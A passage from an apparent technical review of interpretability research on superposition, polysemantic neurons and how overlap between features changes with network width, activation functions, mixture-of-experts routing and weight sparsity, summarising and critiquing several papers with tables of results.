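| 25 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

With 40 classes, the gain had almost vanished at 25 neurons. When the number of classes grew with the number of neurons, at four classes per neuron, the gains were 0.8, 2.3, 1.3 and 0.9 points. They persisted but did not grow steadily. This supports the idea that the ratio of features to neurons matters more than the number of neurons. The evidence is limited because the range of widths was narrow and the number of classes is only a rough proxy for the number of features. Tasks with more classes also started with lower accuracy, which left more room for improvement.

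### The same number of neurons with overlapping inputs

A further comparison tests whether the number of neurons alone explains the gain. Kong and colleagues again copied each neuron and gave every copy as many input weights as in the normal procedure, but chose each copy's inputs independently. Some inputs then fed several copies of a neuron, while others fed none. On CIFAR-100 with CLIP, the results were:

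| Neurons before splitting | Unsplit | Overlapping inputs | Separate inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 51.0% | 50.9% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 64.8% | 65.8% |
| 16 | 69.7% | 71.8% | 72.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| 64 | 78.6% | 78.1% | 78.8% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.1% | 79.4% |

In networks with 32 or more neurons, the version with overlapping inputs did worse than the unsplit network, even though it had as many neurons and weights as the version with separate inputs. More neurons are therefore not enough by themselves. In the narrowest networks, however, the extra neurons provided nearly all of the benefit. With eight neurons, the version with overlapping inputs gained 7 points, compared with 8 for separate inputs, and with four neurons the two versions tied.

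Kong and colleagues attribute the advantage of separate inputs to fewer collisions. But they estimate collisions by assuming that each copy draws its inputs independently, as in the overlapping version, so their estimate gives the same large reduction for both. A simpler explanation is that the overlapping version loses more of what the network has learned. If each of α copies keeps a random share 1/α of a neuron's inputs, the copies together drop a share (1 − 1/α)^α of them, which is 25% for two copies and 32% for four. A wide network that already works well can lose more this way than a narrow one. Starting both versions from random weights would help separate the two explanations, because the network would not yet have learned anything to lose.

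Kong and colleagues also tested a version that chose new random connections at every step of training and used all of them afterwards. It scored below the unsplit network at every width, so the benefit does not come simply from the regularizing effect of leaving out connections at random.

### Less overlap without more accuracy

Interference and accuracy are only correlated in these experiments. Splitting changes the number of neurons, the number of ReLUs and the pattern of connections as well as the overlap, and any of these could affect accuracy. Shi and colleagues also note that the intervention changes the architecture and the weight sparsity, and they found no general result showing that superposition improves parameter efficiency. Extra ReLUs are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Golubeva and colleagues found that widening a network at a fixed number of weights helped even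 when it had no ReLUs.

On CIFAR-100, neurons in split networks were less similar to each other than neurons in unsplit networks at every width tested, even where accuracy hardly improved. Reducing measured overlap therefore does not guarantee a useful gain in accuracy. Some of the remaining overlap in a wide network may be harmless, and some of the measured reduction comes from the masks themselves.

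Kong and colleagues did not attack any of their networks, so the effect on robustness is unknown. In the toy autoencoder, there is a limit on how far an attack can shift a reading. If the same limit held for the eight-clause network, raising the average capacity from 0.49 to 0.87 would cut the maximum shift by a quarter. But the limit assumes that the network reads each feature along the direction that stores it, which the clause network does not do. Removing connections could also make the output depend more on a few inputs.

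The wider CIFAR-100 classifiers would be good candidates for a test because, with 64 neurons, the unsplit and split versions have almost equal accuracy (78.6% and 78.8%) and the same number of weights, but different overlap. An attack on CLIP's 512-number description of the image would test the split layer by itself, while an attack on the pixels could also exploit weaknesses in CLIP.

The networks were small, and none was a transformer. Kong and colleagues present the method as a way to study interference rather than as a practical technique. Splitting neurons barely increases storage, because recording which of four copies a weight belongs to takes only two extra bits per weight. Whether the split network runs as fast as the original depends on how well the hardware handles sparse connections.

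### Entangled neurons in language models

Research on pruning offers some evidence from much larger networks. In *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons in language models that are especially hard to compute with few weights. They recorded each neuron's output before the activation function on ordinary text. Most neurons' outputs roughly followed a bell curve, but a small group had very irregular distributions and tended to give very different outputs for similar inputs. They call these neurons entangled, and measure entanglement by rescaling a neuron's outputs and taking the Wasserstein distance to a bell curve, which is the average distance the outputs would have to move to match that curve.

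Entanglement differs from polysemanticity in that an entangled neuron responds differently to similar things, whereas a polysemantic neuron responds alike to unrelated things. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes the two as complementary. In its experiments on three language models, setting the negative outputs of the most entangled 1% of neurons to zero sharply reduced performance on grammar tests. Doing the same to between 20% and 50% of the least entangled neurons harmed general text prediction about as much but left grammar largely intact.

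Entangled neurons were also unusually sensitive to pruning. In Llama-3-8B, Sawmya and colleagues removed most of the input weights from 3% of the neurons in each feed-forward layer. Performance fell much more when they pruned the most entangled neurons than when they pruned random ones or those with the largest average weights. Removing at least 95% of the input weights from the most entangled neurons made performance on reasoning and mathematics collapse, but doing the same to random neurons did not.

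Leaving these neurons intact and pruning the others harder hurt Llama-2-7B's performance. With 70% of all weights removed, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 12.7 when all neurons were pruned equally and 14.7 when the most entangled 3% kept all their weights. Protecting more neurons raised perplexity further, because the others had to lose too many weights.

Sawmya and colleagues had more success by splitting up the inputs. They sorted the inputs to each layer into 16 groups and made a separately pruned copy of the layer's weights for each group, so each copy of a neuron handles a narrower range of inputs. This helped entangled neurons more than random ones. With half the weights removed from the feed-forward layers of Llama-2-7B, perplexity was 5.58, compared with 5.71 for a single pruned copy and 5.12 for the original model.

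The result fits the idea that a neuron with few weights does better if it has less to tell apart. But fixed parameter expansion divides one set of weights among the copies, whereas this method gives every copy its own set. Each input passes through only one copy, so computation hardly grows. However, 16 copies with half their weights removed have eight times as many non-zero weights as the original layer.

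## What happens to overlap and to single neurons as networks grow

Unlike a network with split neurons, an ordinary larger network usually has more weights and depth as well as more width, and has room to learn more features. Researchers have compared networks of different sizes to see whether larger ones have less overlap between feature directions and single neurons that are easier to interpret.

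### Why squared overlap falls as 1/m

Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. If we rotate the axes so that the first direction lies along one of them, the overlap is the second direction's entry on that axis. The second direction's squared entries add up to 1 across m axes, so each averages 1/m. Even the best arrangement hardly improves on this when features far outnumber dimensions. With 50,000 features, the lowest possible typical overlap is 0.031 at width 1,000 and 0.015 at width 4,000, compared with 0.032 and 0.016 for random directions.

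Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used this fact to explain why larger language models predict text better. They started with a version of Elhage and colleagues' autoencoder that had 10,240 features and 8 to 1,024 dimensions. Some features appeared much more often than others, and inputs had one active feature on average.

The experiment used weight decay to control how many features the network stored. Ordinary weight decay made the network drop the rarer features and keep roughly one per dimension. Reversing the penalty, so that training pushed every feature's vector towards length 1, made the network store all the features.

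When the network drops features, its loss comes from the features it leaves out, so the benefit of extra width depends on how common those are. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^1.5, doubling the width should lower the loss by only about 30%. When the network stored every feature, doubling the width roughly halved the loss under three very different frequency distributions. The loss fell as 1/m^α, where m is the width and α ranged from 0.89 to 1.01. The word "robust" in the title refers to the stability of this scaling law, not to resistance to attack.

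A simplified case shows where the 1/m comes from. Suppose one feature is active, with value 1, and no two directions overlap by more than 1/√m. Each absent feature then gets a false reading of at most 1/√m. A bias of −1/√m followed by a ReLU removes all the false readings, however many features there are, but it also lowers the true reading by 1/√m. The squared error is therefore 1/m. At width 100, the reading is 0.9 instead of 1, and the squared error is 0.01. At width 400, the reading is 0.95 and the squared error is 0.0025. Longer direction vectors could correct the reading for one feature value, but not for every value at once.

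In a layer of width m, at most m(m + 1)/2 feature directions can all overlap equally at the minimum, so the limit at width 100 is 5,050. In the trained networks, about m²/2 of the most frequent features came close to this minimum. Rarer features overlapped more, and in some networks their average squared overlap stayed near 1 as the width grew. Extra width can therefore reduce overlap for common features without reducing it much for rare ones.

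Whether the loss falls along with the overlap depends on how the overlap is reduced. Adding dimensions reduced both. Using weight decay to make the network drop features also reduced the overlap, but it raised the loss at a given width. Liu and colleagues suggest encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones.

### The output layer of language models

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They measured overlap only in the output layer, which has one direction for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. The model scores each token by the dot product of that token's direction with the final activation vector. Tokens therefore stand in for features, and d is the size of the vocabulary.

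The average squared overlap between token directions roughly followed 1/m. The measurements were noisy, and the researchers did not fit a line to them. Random directions would also follow this trend, so the trend is not evidence that training found an efficient arrangement.

Language models train on a different loss from the autoencoder, but Liu and colleagues argue that squared overlap matters for them too. If the final activation vector points along the correct token's direction, each wrong token gets a score x proportional to its overlap with that direction. The loss depends on eˣ for each wrong token, which is about 1 + x + x²/2 when x is small. The sum of the x terms depends mainly on the language, because tokens that can continue the same text tend to have similar directions. The x² terms are proportional to the squared overlaps, which fall as 1/m.

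They then fitted the models' actual loss on four collections of text with the formula

loss = C/m^a + a constant for each model family and text collection

The constant is included because no model can predict text perfectly. The best fit gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width reduces the first term to about 53% of its size, compared with 50% if a were exactly 1. Published results for another set of models, Chinchilla, gave a = 0.88 ± 0.06.

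This exponent describes the loss, not the overlap, and other causes could produce a similar one. One is depth, since larger models in these families are also deeper. Liu and colleagues accept that part of the loss depends on depth, and assume that this part shrinks at a similar rate. They also cite a theory in which loss falls as 1/m because a wider network averages out the noise of many parts doing the same job, although the theory applies mainly to networks with capacity to spare. The fit supports the interference account but can't establish it, because nobody changed the overlap while keeping the rest of the model fixed.

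Extra width is also more likely to reduce overlap in the output layer than in earlier layers, because the vocabulary doesn't grow when the layer gets wider. Earlier layers have no fixed list of features, so their new dimensions can be used to store additional features.

### Word and class information in small networks

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, also fixed in advance what the network had to learn. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 256 neurons on an artificial language with 60 words and four grammatical classes. They then divided the hidden activations into three parts, one for the word ("walk" in general), one for the class (verbs in general) and one for the combination ("walk" as a verb).

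They measured overlap as the amount of the word part that lay in the directions the class part used, divided by the amount expected by chance. In networks with ReLUs, this ratio fell by about a third each time the width doubled. The corresponding ratio for the combination part and the other two parts together fell by about a quarter. Since the class part has at most three dimensions, the word-class overlap expected by chance is at most 3/m, which also shrinks as the layer widens. The actual overlap between word and class therefore fell faster than the ratio.

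The wider networks also reproduced the language much more accurately, as one would expect if the narrow layers had forced different kinds of information to share directions.

In networks with a linear hidden layer, by contrast, the ratio for word and class did not change with width, and the ratio for the combination part rose from 0.45 to 0.78. Extra dimensions therefore separated the information more than expected by chance only in networks with a ReLU.

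The experiment compares whole groups of directions, so it could miss overlap between individual features within a group. Houghton and colleagues also applied the method to six pretrained language models. In those models, the word and class parts were nearly at right angles, but the combination part overlapped with both and carried additional information about the class. Some of the overlap in a large model may therefore be useful.

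### Finding features in single neurons

Less overlap between directions would not by itself make individual neurons easier to interpret. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) examined neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probing, in which a simple classifier detects a feature from the activations of at most k neurons. If it succeeds with k = 1, a single neuron is enough to identify the feature. They tested more than 100 features, such as a text's language, a file's programming language and a person's occupation.

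On average, larger models represented a feature with fewer neurons, but the trend varied by feature. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect from a few neurons. Little changed for parts of speech and compound words, possibly because the small models had already learned them.

Some features may also split as the model grows. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and emphasis in online posts. A probe for capital letters would then need several neurons in the larger model, even though each neuron is more specific.

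One type of neuron responded almost only to French text. Gurnee and colleagues fixed its output at zero and measured the effect. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, this raised the loss on French text by 8% on average. In the largest, which has about 524,000, removing one French neuron raised it by only 0.2%. The larger model probably spreads its processing of French over many more neurons, so the smaller effect does not mean that its French neuron is more polysemantic.

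Neurons in the early layers were far more polysemantic. Many detect phrases such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Some neurons distinguished one such phrase almost perfectly from other phrases containing the same words. But when the researchers ran the model on much more text, these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. A successful single-neuron probe therefore doesn't show that the neuron is monosemantic.

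A model can identify a phrase by combining neurons, even when each neuron also responds to other phrases. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that all responded to "social security". Other phrases sometimes activated them more strongly, but the sum of the three was almost always highest for "social security". Only one two-word phrase can end at a given place in a text, so two of these features never occur there together. Sharing neurons does little harm in such cases, and separating the features in a larger model would bring little benefit.

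The early layers in every model also had large input weights and strongly negative biases, which theory predicts for neurons that store many features in superposition. This indirect evidence suggests that superposition persisted in those layers even in the larger models.

### Image networks tested by people

Whether a neuron is easy to interpret depends partly on the person looking at it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, therefore tested how well people understood 767 units in nine image networks. A unit is either a neuron or a channel, which applies the same detector across the whole image. The networks had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

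Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. About 76,000 of the more than 130,000 responses passed the quality checks.

With real photographs as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time for every network. Neither larger networks nor more training data improved participants' accuracy. The nine networks included ResNet-50 and a wider version of it. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Two of the newest designs, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, scored below GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest network.

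The 80% figure also overstates how well people understood the units, because it comes from pairs in which one image was among the most activating in the dataset and the other among the least. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with slightly less extreme images on two networks, the scores dropped sharply.

The test does not measure polysemanticity directly. GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, contains the neuron that responds to cats and cars. If the example images for that neuron showed both, a participant could easily choose a cat over an unrelated picture, and the neuron would score well. A neuron that responds only to one subtle texture might score badly even though it is monosemantic. The experiment shows that units in larger networks were not easier to understand, but it does not show that the same share of them was polysemantic.

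An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored higher than the ordinary version when the examples were images produced by feature visualisation, though real photographs still helped participants more. It may have scored higher because its visualisations were clearer, since those from ordinary networks can contain patterns that activate a unit strongly but mean little to people.

### Seventy million units

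Human tests are too expensive for whole networks. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar images look. Its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.98 for the averages of the nine networks and at 0.80 for individual units. It also predicted which untested units people would find easy or hard.

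The researchers scored more than 70 million units in 835 image networks. The networks' average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. The best-understood units scored about the same in every network, so most of the difference between networks came from the units that were hardest to understand. Some networks had a separate group of units that scored close to chance.

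The same decline appeared while a single network, a ResNet-50, was training. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then fell as its accuracy improved. The network's width did not change, so a shortage of dimensions cannot be the only influence. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognise.

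Comparing layers gives more support to the idea that width helps. Layers that were wide relative to the rest of their network had higher scores. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation was 0.94, but it comes from only five averages, which hide most of the variation between layers. Depth could also explain part of the pattern, because later layers often have more units and generally scored higher. An experiment that widened one layer at a time could separate the effects of width and depth.

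### More clean neurons but a smaller share

In 2025, Wang, Di and colleagues, in *Learning Towards Emergence*, returned to the Pythia models. Instead of searching for the best neuron for each feature, they picked 1,000 neurons at random from each of six models. Their score measures how unusual a neuron's output is:

score = (output − average output)² / variance

If a neuron has an average output of 1 and a variance of 4, an output of 7 gives a score of 9. A neuron's score averages about 1 over all inputs. For each neuron, the researchers found the feature, such as French text, that gave the highest average score. A neuron that responds to that feature and little else should score well above 1 on it.

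These scores fell as the models grew, so a typical neuron in a large model matched any single feature on the list less closely. But the list contained only broad features, such as languages and sources of text. A neuron for French legal vocabulary would be inactive on most French text and score low, even if it had just one meaning. If larger models have more specialised neurons like this, the scores could fall without any increase in polysemanticity.

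Wang and colleagues suspect that having fewer monosemantic neurons helps large models perform better, and they developed a training method that suppresses such neurons. The toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues became monosemantic with no increase in loss, which is evidence against this as a general rule.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) may explain why some studies find cleaner neurons in larger models and others do not. Dravid and colleagues looked for neurons that behave alike in independently trained models. For language models, they ran two models on the same roughly 10 million tokens and compared the activations of every pair of neurons across the two. Two neurons matched if each was the other's closest counterpart.

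The language models had up to 30 billion parameters and the image models up to 5 billion. In both, the number of matched neurons grew in proportion to the total number of neurons raised to a power of about 0.5 to 0.7. From the smallest language models to the largest, the total rose about 50-fold, from about 40,000 neurons to about 2 million. With a power of 0.6, the number of matched neurons would grow about tenfold over that range, while their share of all neurons would fall to about a fifth of its starting value. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend.

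The matched neurons also became more selective and closer to monosemantic as the models grew. The unmatched neurons remained less selective and made up a growing share of the total. This is consistent with both sets of results from the Pythia models. Gurnee and colleagues searched for the best neurons and found more dedicated ones in larger models, while Wang and colleagues sampled at random and mostly got neurons that were not dedicated.

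Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which features compete for neurons. The most important features get a neuron mostly to themselves, and because the same features tend to be important in different networks, these neurons match across networks. Less important features share neurons in combinations that differ from one network to another. As the network grows, more features get their own neuron, but the number of features that share neurons grows faster.

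The model assumes that features outnumber neurons at every size, so the results are not independent evidence that they do. Some of the unmatched neurons may be monosemantic. If one network has a single neuron for sport and another has separate neurons for football and hockey, at most one of those two can match the sport neuron.

### Less overlap per pair with equally mixed neurons

The overlap between two features can fall while the neurons stay as polysemantic as before. The table compares a layer of 1,000 neurons and 10,000 features with three layers of 2,000 neurons each. The overlaps shown are the smallest possible, and the last column assumes that each feature uses five neurons.

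| Width (m) | Features (d) | Squared overlap per pair | Total squared overlap per feature | Features per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.00090 | 9 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 0.00040 | 4 | 25 |
| 2,000 | 20,000 | 0.00045 | 9 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 40,000 | 0.00048 | 19 | 100 |

Doubling the width roughly halves the overlap per pair in every case, but the other two columns depend on how many features the wider layer learns. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how crowded the layer is from the 1/m fall in overlap per pair unless we also know the number of features.

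Nobody has counted the features in a large language model, but there are reasons to expect more features than neurons. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of people's names. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has about 5 million neurons and has probably learned the names of more people than that. Names are only one kind of feature, and a larger model can always learn rarer names.

Neurons can also stay mixed because features don't line up with them, even when the features don't overlap, as in the rotated pair described earlier. Gurnee and colleagues found some alignment in the Pythia models, where single neurons detected compound words better than random directions did, but their comparison doesn't measure how many neurons serve only one feature.

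The studies of language models also measured different parts of the network. Liu and colleagues measured overlap between token directions in the output layer. Gurnee and colleagues examined neurons inside the feed-forward layers, as did Dravid and colleagues. In a larger model, token directions could move further apart while feed-forward neurons took on more features, and measuring one would not reveal the change in the other.

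## Architectures that limit which neurons or weights are used

When a network grows, training determines whether the new neurons separate existing features or represent new ones. Researchers have also tried to design networks that keep features separate, either by penalising features that spread over several neurons or by reducing the compute needed to give features their own neurons.

### An activation function that favours single neurons

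Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function in language models to encourage features to line up with neurons. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's value by a fraction that depends on all the neurons in the layer:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₘ))

The fraction is close to 1 for a neuron far above all the others and close to 0 for one far below the strongest. In a layer of four neurons, a feature stored on one neuron as (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while a feature spread evenly as (2, 2, 2, 2) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Both vectors start with length 4, but the first keeps 95% of that length and the second keeps 25%. Strong neurons also weaken each other, even when they store separate features. If two such features are present together, (4, 4, 0, 0) becomes about (2, 2, 0, 0).

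With SoLU alone, neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Adding LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's output to a standard size, removed this disadvantage. Each SoLU model, up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, then performed like an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size.

Team members looked at passages that strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model it came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron and judged whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons passed. With 64 layers, 33% and 42% passed. The team examined 60 neurons from each model, so the 64-layer difference is only five neurons and could be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU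 scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so SoLU did not produce the whole gain.

The team examined the neurons before LayerNorm, which can restore what SoLU suppresses. SoLU shrinks a feature spread over many neurons, but LayerNorm gives the same output whether its input vector is large or small. If no neuron is strongly active, LayerNorm enlarges the feature again and the next layer can read it. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after LayerNorm than before it. This check was informal and not blind, but it fits the idea that some features had moved into small activations, where the main test would miss them.

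Elhage and colleagues regard the loss and recovery of performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, because performance recovered once features spread across neurons could pass through the layer. However, they had originally added LayerNorm to improve training, and this effect may also have contributed to the recovery.

They also later lost confidence in the neuron test. A neuron can respond to one thing when strongly active and to many others when weakly active, and their further experiments suggested a particular risk of this when designers optimise for clean strong activations. They did not measure overlap between feature directions or attack the models. SoLU adds no dimensions, so a layer that has to represent more features than it has neurons still has too few dimensions to give each feature its own.

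### Why running fewer neurons might reduce mixing

A mixture-of-experts network divides a layer's neurons into blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few experts for each input. Elhage and colleagues predicted in their later work on toy models that such networks would have less superposition.

Their argument is about the amount of computation. Suppose four features are each active on 1% of inputs, independently of one another. An ordinary network computes every neuron on every input, so giving each feature its own neuron takes four times as much computation as having all four share one. If a network computed only active neurons, it would average about 0.039 neuron computations per input with the shared neuron and 0.04 with separate ones. Separate neurons would therefore avoid interference with almost no extra computation. Real mixture-of-experts networks get only part of this benefit,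 because they compute every neuron in a chosen expert, including the inactive ones.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested the prediction by dividing the toy autoencoder into experts. Each network had 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions in total.

| Experts | Dimensions per expert | Experts used per input | Dimensions used per input |
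|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary network) | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The ordinary network stored the most features per dimension, and this number fell as the number of experts rose. The networks with experts tended to store about one feature per dimension, or roughly 20 of the 100 features. Less overlap therefore went together with fewer stored features, much as in the adversarially trained autoencoders. The ordinary network also had the lowest loss at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

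The trend across the networks with experts is less certain because the paper defines its measure ambiguously. The formula divides a weighted sum over the experts by the number of experts used per input. The paper describes the weights both as the probability of using each expert and as each expert's average share of the output. The probabilities add up to the number of experts used, but the shares add up to 1. If the calculation used shares, the results for the last two networks in the table would be too low by factors of two and five. The comparison between the ordinary network and the one with four experts holds either way.

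This experiment gave the networks with experts no extra dimensions, whereas the 2022 argument concerned using more neurons for the same computation. Chaudhari and colleagues came closer to testing that argument in smaller experiments with two or three features. There, each expert was as wide as the whole ordinary network, so adding experts increased the total number of dimensions but not the number used per input. Average loss fell as they added experts, and features generally overlapped less. The largest of these networks had at least as many total dimensions as features, so one would expect less overlap.

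However, having enough dimensions in total did not guarantee that features were kept separate. In another test, 10 experts with 10 dimensions each had to handle 100 features, or one dimension per feature. Over 100 training runs starting from ordinary random weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts had no feature with a dimension to itself.

A likely reason is that the router sends each input to one expert, which has to represent all the features active in that input. A feature that occurs in many combinations may then have to be represented in many experts. Chaudhari and colleagues describe a network that avoids all overlap by having one expert for every combination of active features. With 100 features and three active at a time, it would need 161,700 experts. Each input would use only three dimensions, but the network would have 485,100 in total, although 100 are enough to store all the features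 at right angles.

Chaudhari and colleagues call features "monosemantic" when they do not overlap, whether or not they line up with neurons, so their results concern overlap and accuracy. The researchers did not test how interpretable the neurons were or how well the networks resisted attack.

### Experts in real language models

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) examined neurons in 12 existing language models, some with experts and some without. It used sparse probing, the method Gurnee and colleagues applied to the Pythia models, to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and LaTeX commands, from the activations of 1 to 64 neurons.

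Probes on mixture-of-experts models often did nearly as well with one neuron as with many, while probes on ordinary models usually needed several. The gap in performance between the two kinds of model was largest when probes used a single neuron. Models that use a smaller share of their experts on each token also scored higher. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts, did better than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter.

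Total size does not seem to explain the difference. OLMoE-1B-7B has 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion per token. It scored well above OLMo-7B, which has about the same total size but uses all its parameters on every token.

However, Herbst and colleagues chose the probes in a way that favours models with many experts. For each concept, they tried every expert in every layer and reported the best result, so a model with more experts had more chances of a high score. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. They started with 5,000 tokens per concept, so an expert that received 6% of them had about 300, of which 75 were for testing. The highest of many scores on such small samples is likely to be partly luck.

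Routing can also make the test easier. The probes' score, F1, combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true examples found. If half the tokens contain the concept, a probe that labels every token positive has an F1 of 0.67. If 90% of the tokens routed to an expert contain the concept, the same probe reaches 0.95 unless the experimenter rebalances the sample.

This filtering is also part of how the network works, since an expert's neuron affects the output only on tokens that reach the expert. A neuron could be capable of responding to many unrelated things, while the tokens that reach it contain only one of them. As with the Pythia models, a successful probe for one concept can't show whether this is so.

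Herbst and colleagues also treated whole experts as units. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each expert from the text on which it had the most effect, and used the description to pick out new examples. Most descriptions had an F1 above 0.8. For example, one expert in OLMoE mainly promotes the closing brackets of LaTeX commands. Such an expert can be easy to describe even if its neurons are mixed. They accept that some superposition probably remains inside experts, and that features may also overlap between experts. They did not measure this overlap or robustness to attack.

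### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, every neuron can connect to every channel, which makes it easy to spread a feature over many of them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) removed most of these connections by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step and setting the rest to zero. They gradually increased the share of zeros until only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. They also limited how many activations could be non-zero, usually to a quarter at each point in the network.

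The zeros also give meaning to the axes of the residual stream (the running total passed between layers), because rotating these axes would turn most of the zeros into non-zero weights and exceed the limit on how many are allowed. Researchers can therefore ask what each axis represents, whereas in an ordinary transformer the axes are arbitrary.

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest part of the network that could do the task alone. They froze as many neurons and channels as possible at their average values while keeping the loss at 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They measured the circuit's size by counting the non-zero weights connecting the neurons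 and channels that weren't frozen.

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same loss on Python code. Circuit size here is the number of connections, so part of the reduction comes from having fewer connections between the same number of neurons. If 20 neurons read from 20 channels, an ordinary network has 400 connections between them, but a network with one non-zero weight in ten has about 40. The count can therefore fall even if the task needs as many neurons as before and the features overlap just as much.

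Direct inspection provides better evidence that the parts have clear roles. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so their other roles are few enough to check. Gao and colleagues found that some but not all of the nodes were monosemantic on the full training data.

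### More width with the same number of weights

Gao and colleagues also widened their models while keeping the number of layers and non-zero weights fixed. The wider models had lower loss and smaller circuits. Making a model sparser at a fixed width gave smaller circuits but higher loss.

This resembles splitting neurons without adding parameters, but in language models trained from the start with few non-zero weights. The wider model has fewer of these weights per neuron and more possible positions for them. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of positions, which adds about two bits of information per non-zero weight. The lower loss could therefore come from the extra room for features or from the larger choice of connections. Gao and colleagues did not measure how much feature directions overlap, which might have helped distinguish the two explanations.

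Some mixing remained, especially in circuits for harder tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition across small groups of neurons may help the network. Alternatively, the models may still be too narrow. Most had 2,048 channels, while sparse autoencoders often use millions of directions.

### How well the small circuits explain the models

A small circuit can solve a task differently from the full model, because freezing the other neurons at their averages removes variation that the full model might use. Gao and colleagues found that removing the circuit from the full model severely harmed performance on the task. Their circuits failed a stricter test, which replaces supposedly irrelevant values with values from other inputs instead of averages.

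Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the main results but found evidence that the circuits do not match the model's actual computations. Smaller circuits therefore may not mean that features are less entangled across the whole model.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights instead of circuits. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model propose a rule describing those places, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, if restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and if the rule covered no more than half of the text. The table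 shows how many of the non-zero weights they sampled had a rule that passed reliably on new text.

| Model | Share of weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. But the difference between them could arise without any reduction in superposition. The sparse model has about one-fiftieth as many non-zero weights, so each tends to matter more and its effects are easier to detect. In the ordinary models, very few weights had a large effect on their own.

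The rules also describe when a weight matters rather than what it does, and most concern a single token. In one neuron that responds to numbers, each of the nine non-zero input weights had its own rule, including rules for numbers with one, two or three digits. A neuron that looks monosemantic can thus combine several narrower features, and whether it counts as polysemantic depends on how finely one divides those features.

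### The cost, and a successful attack

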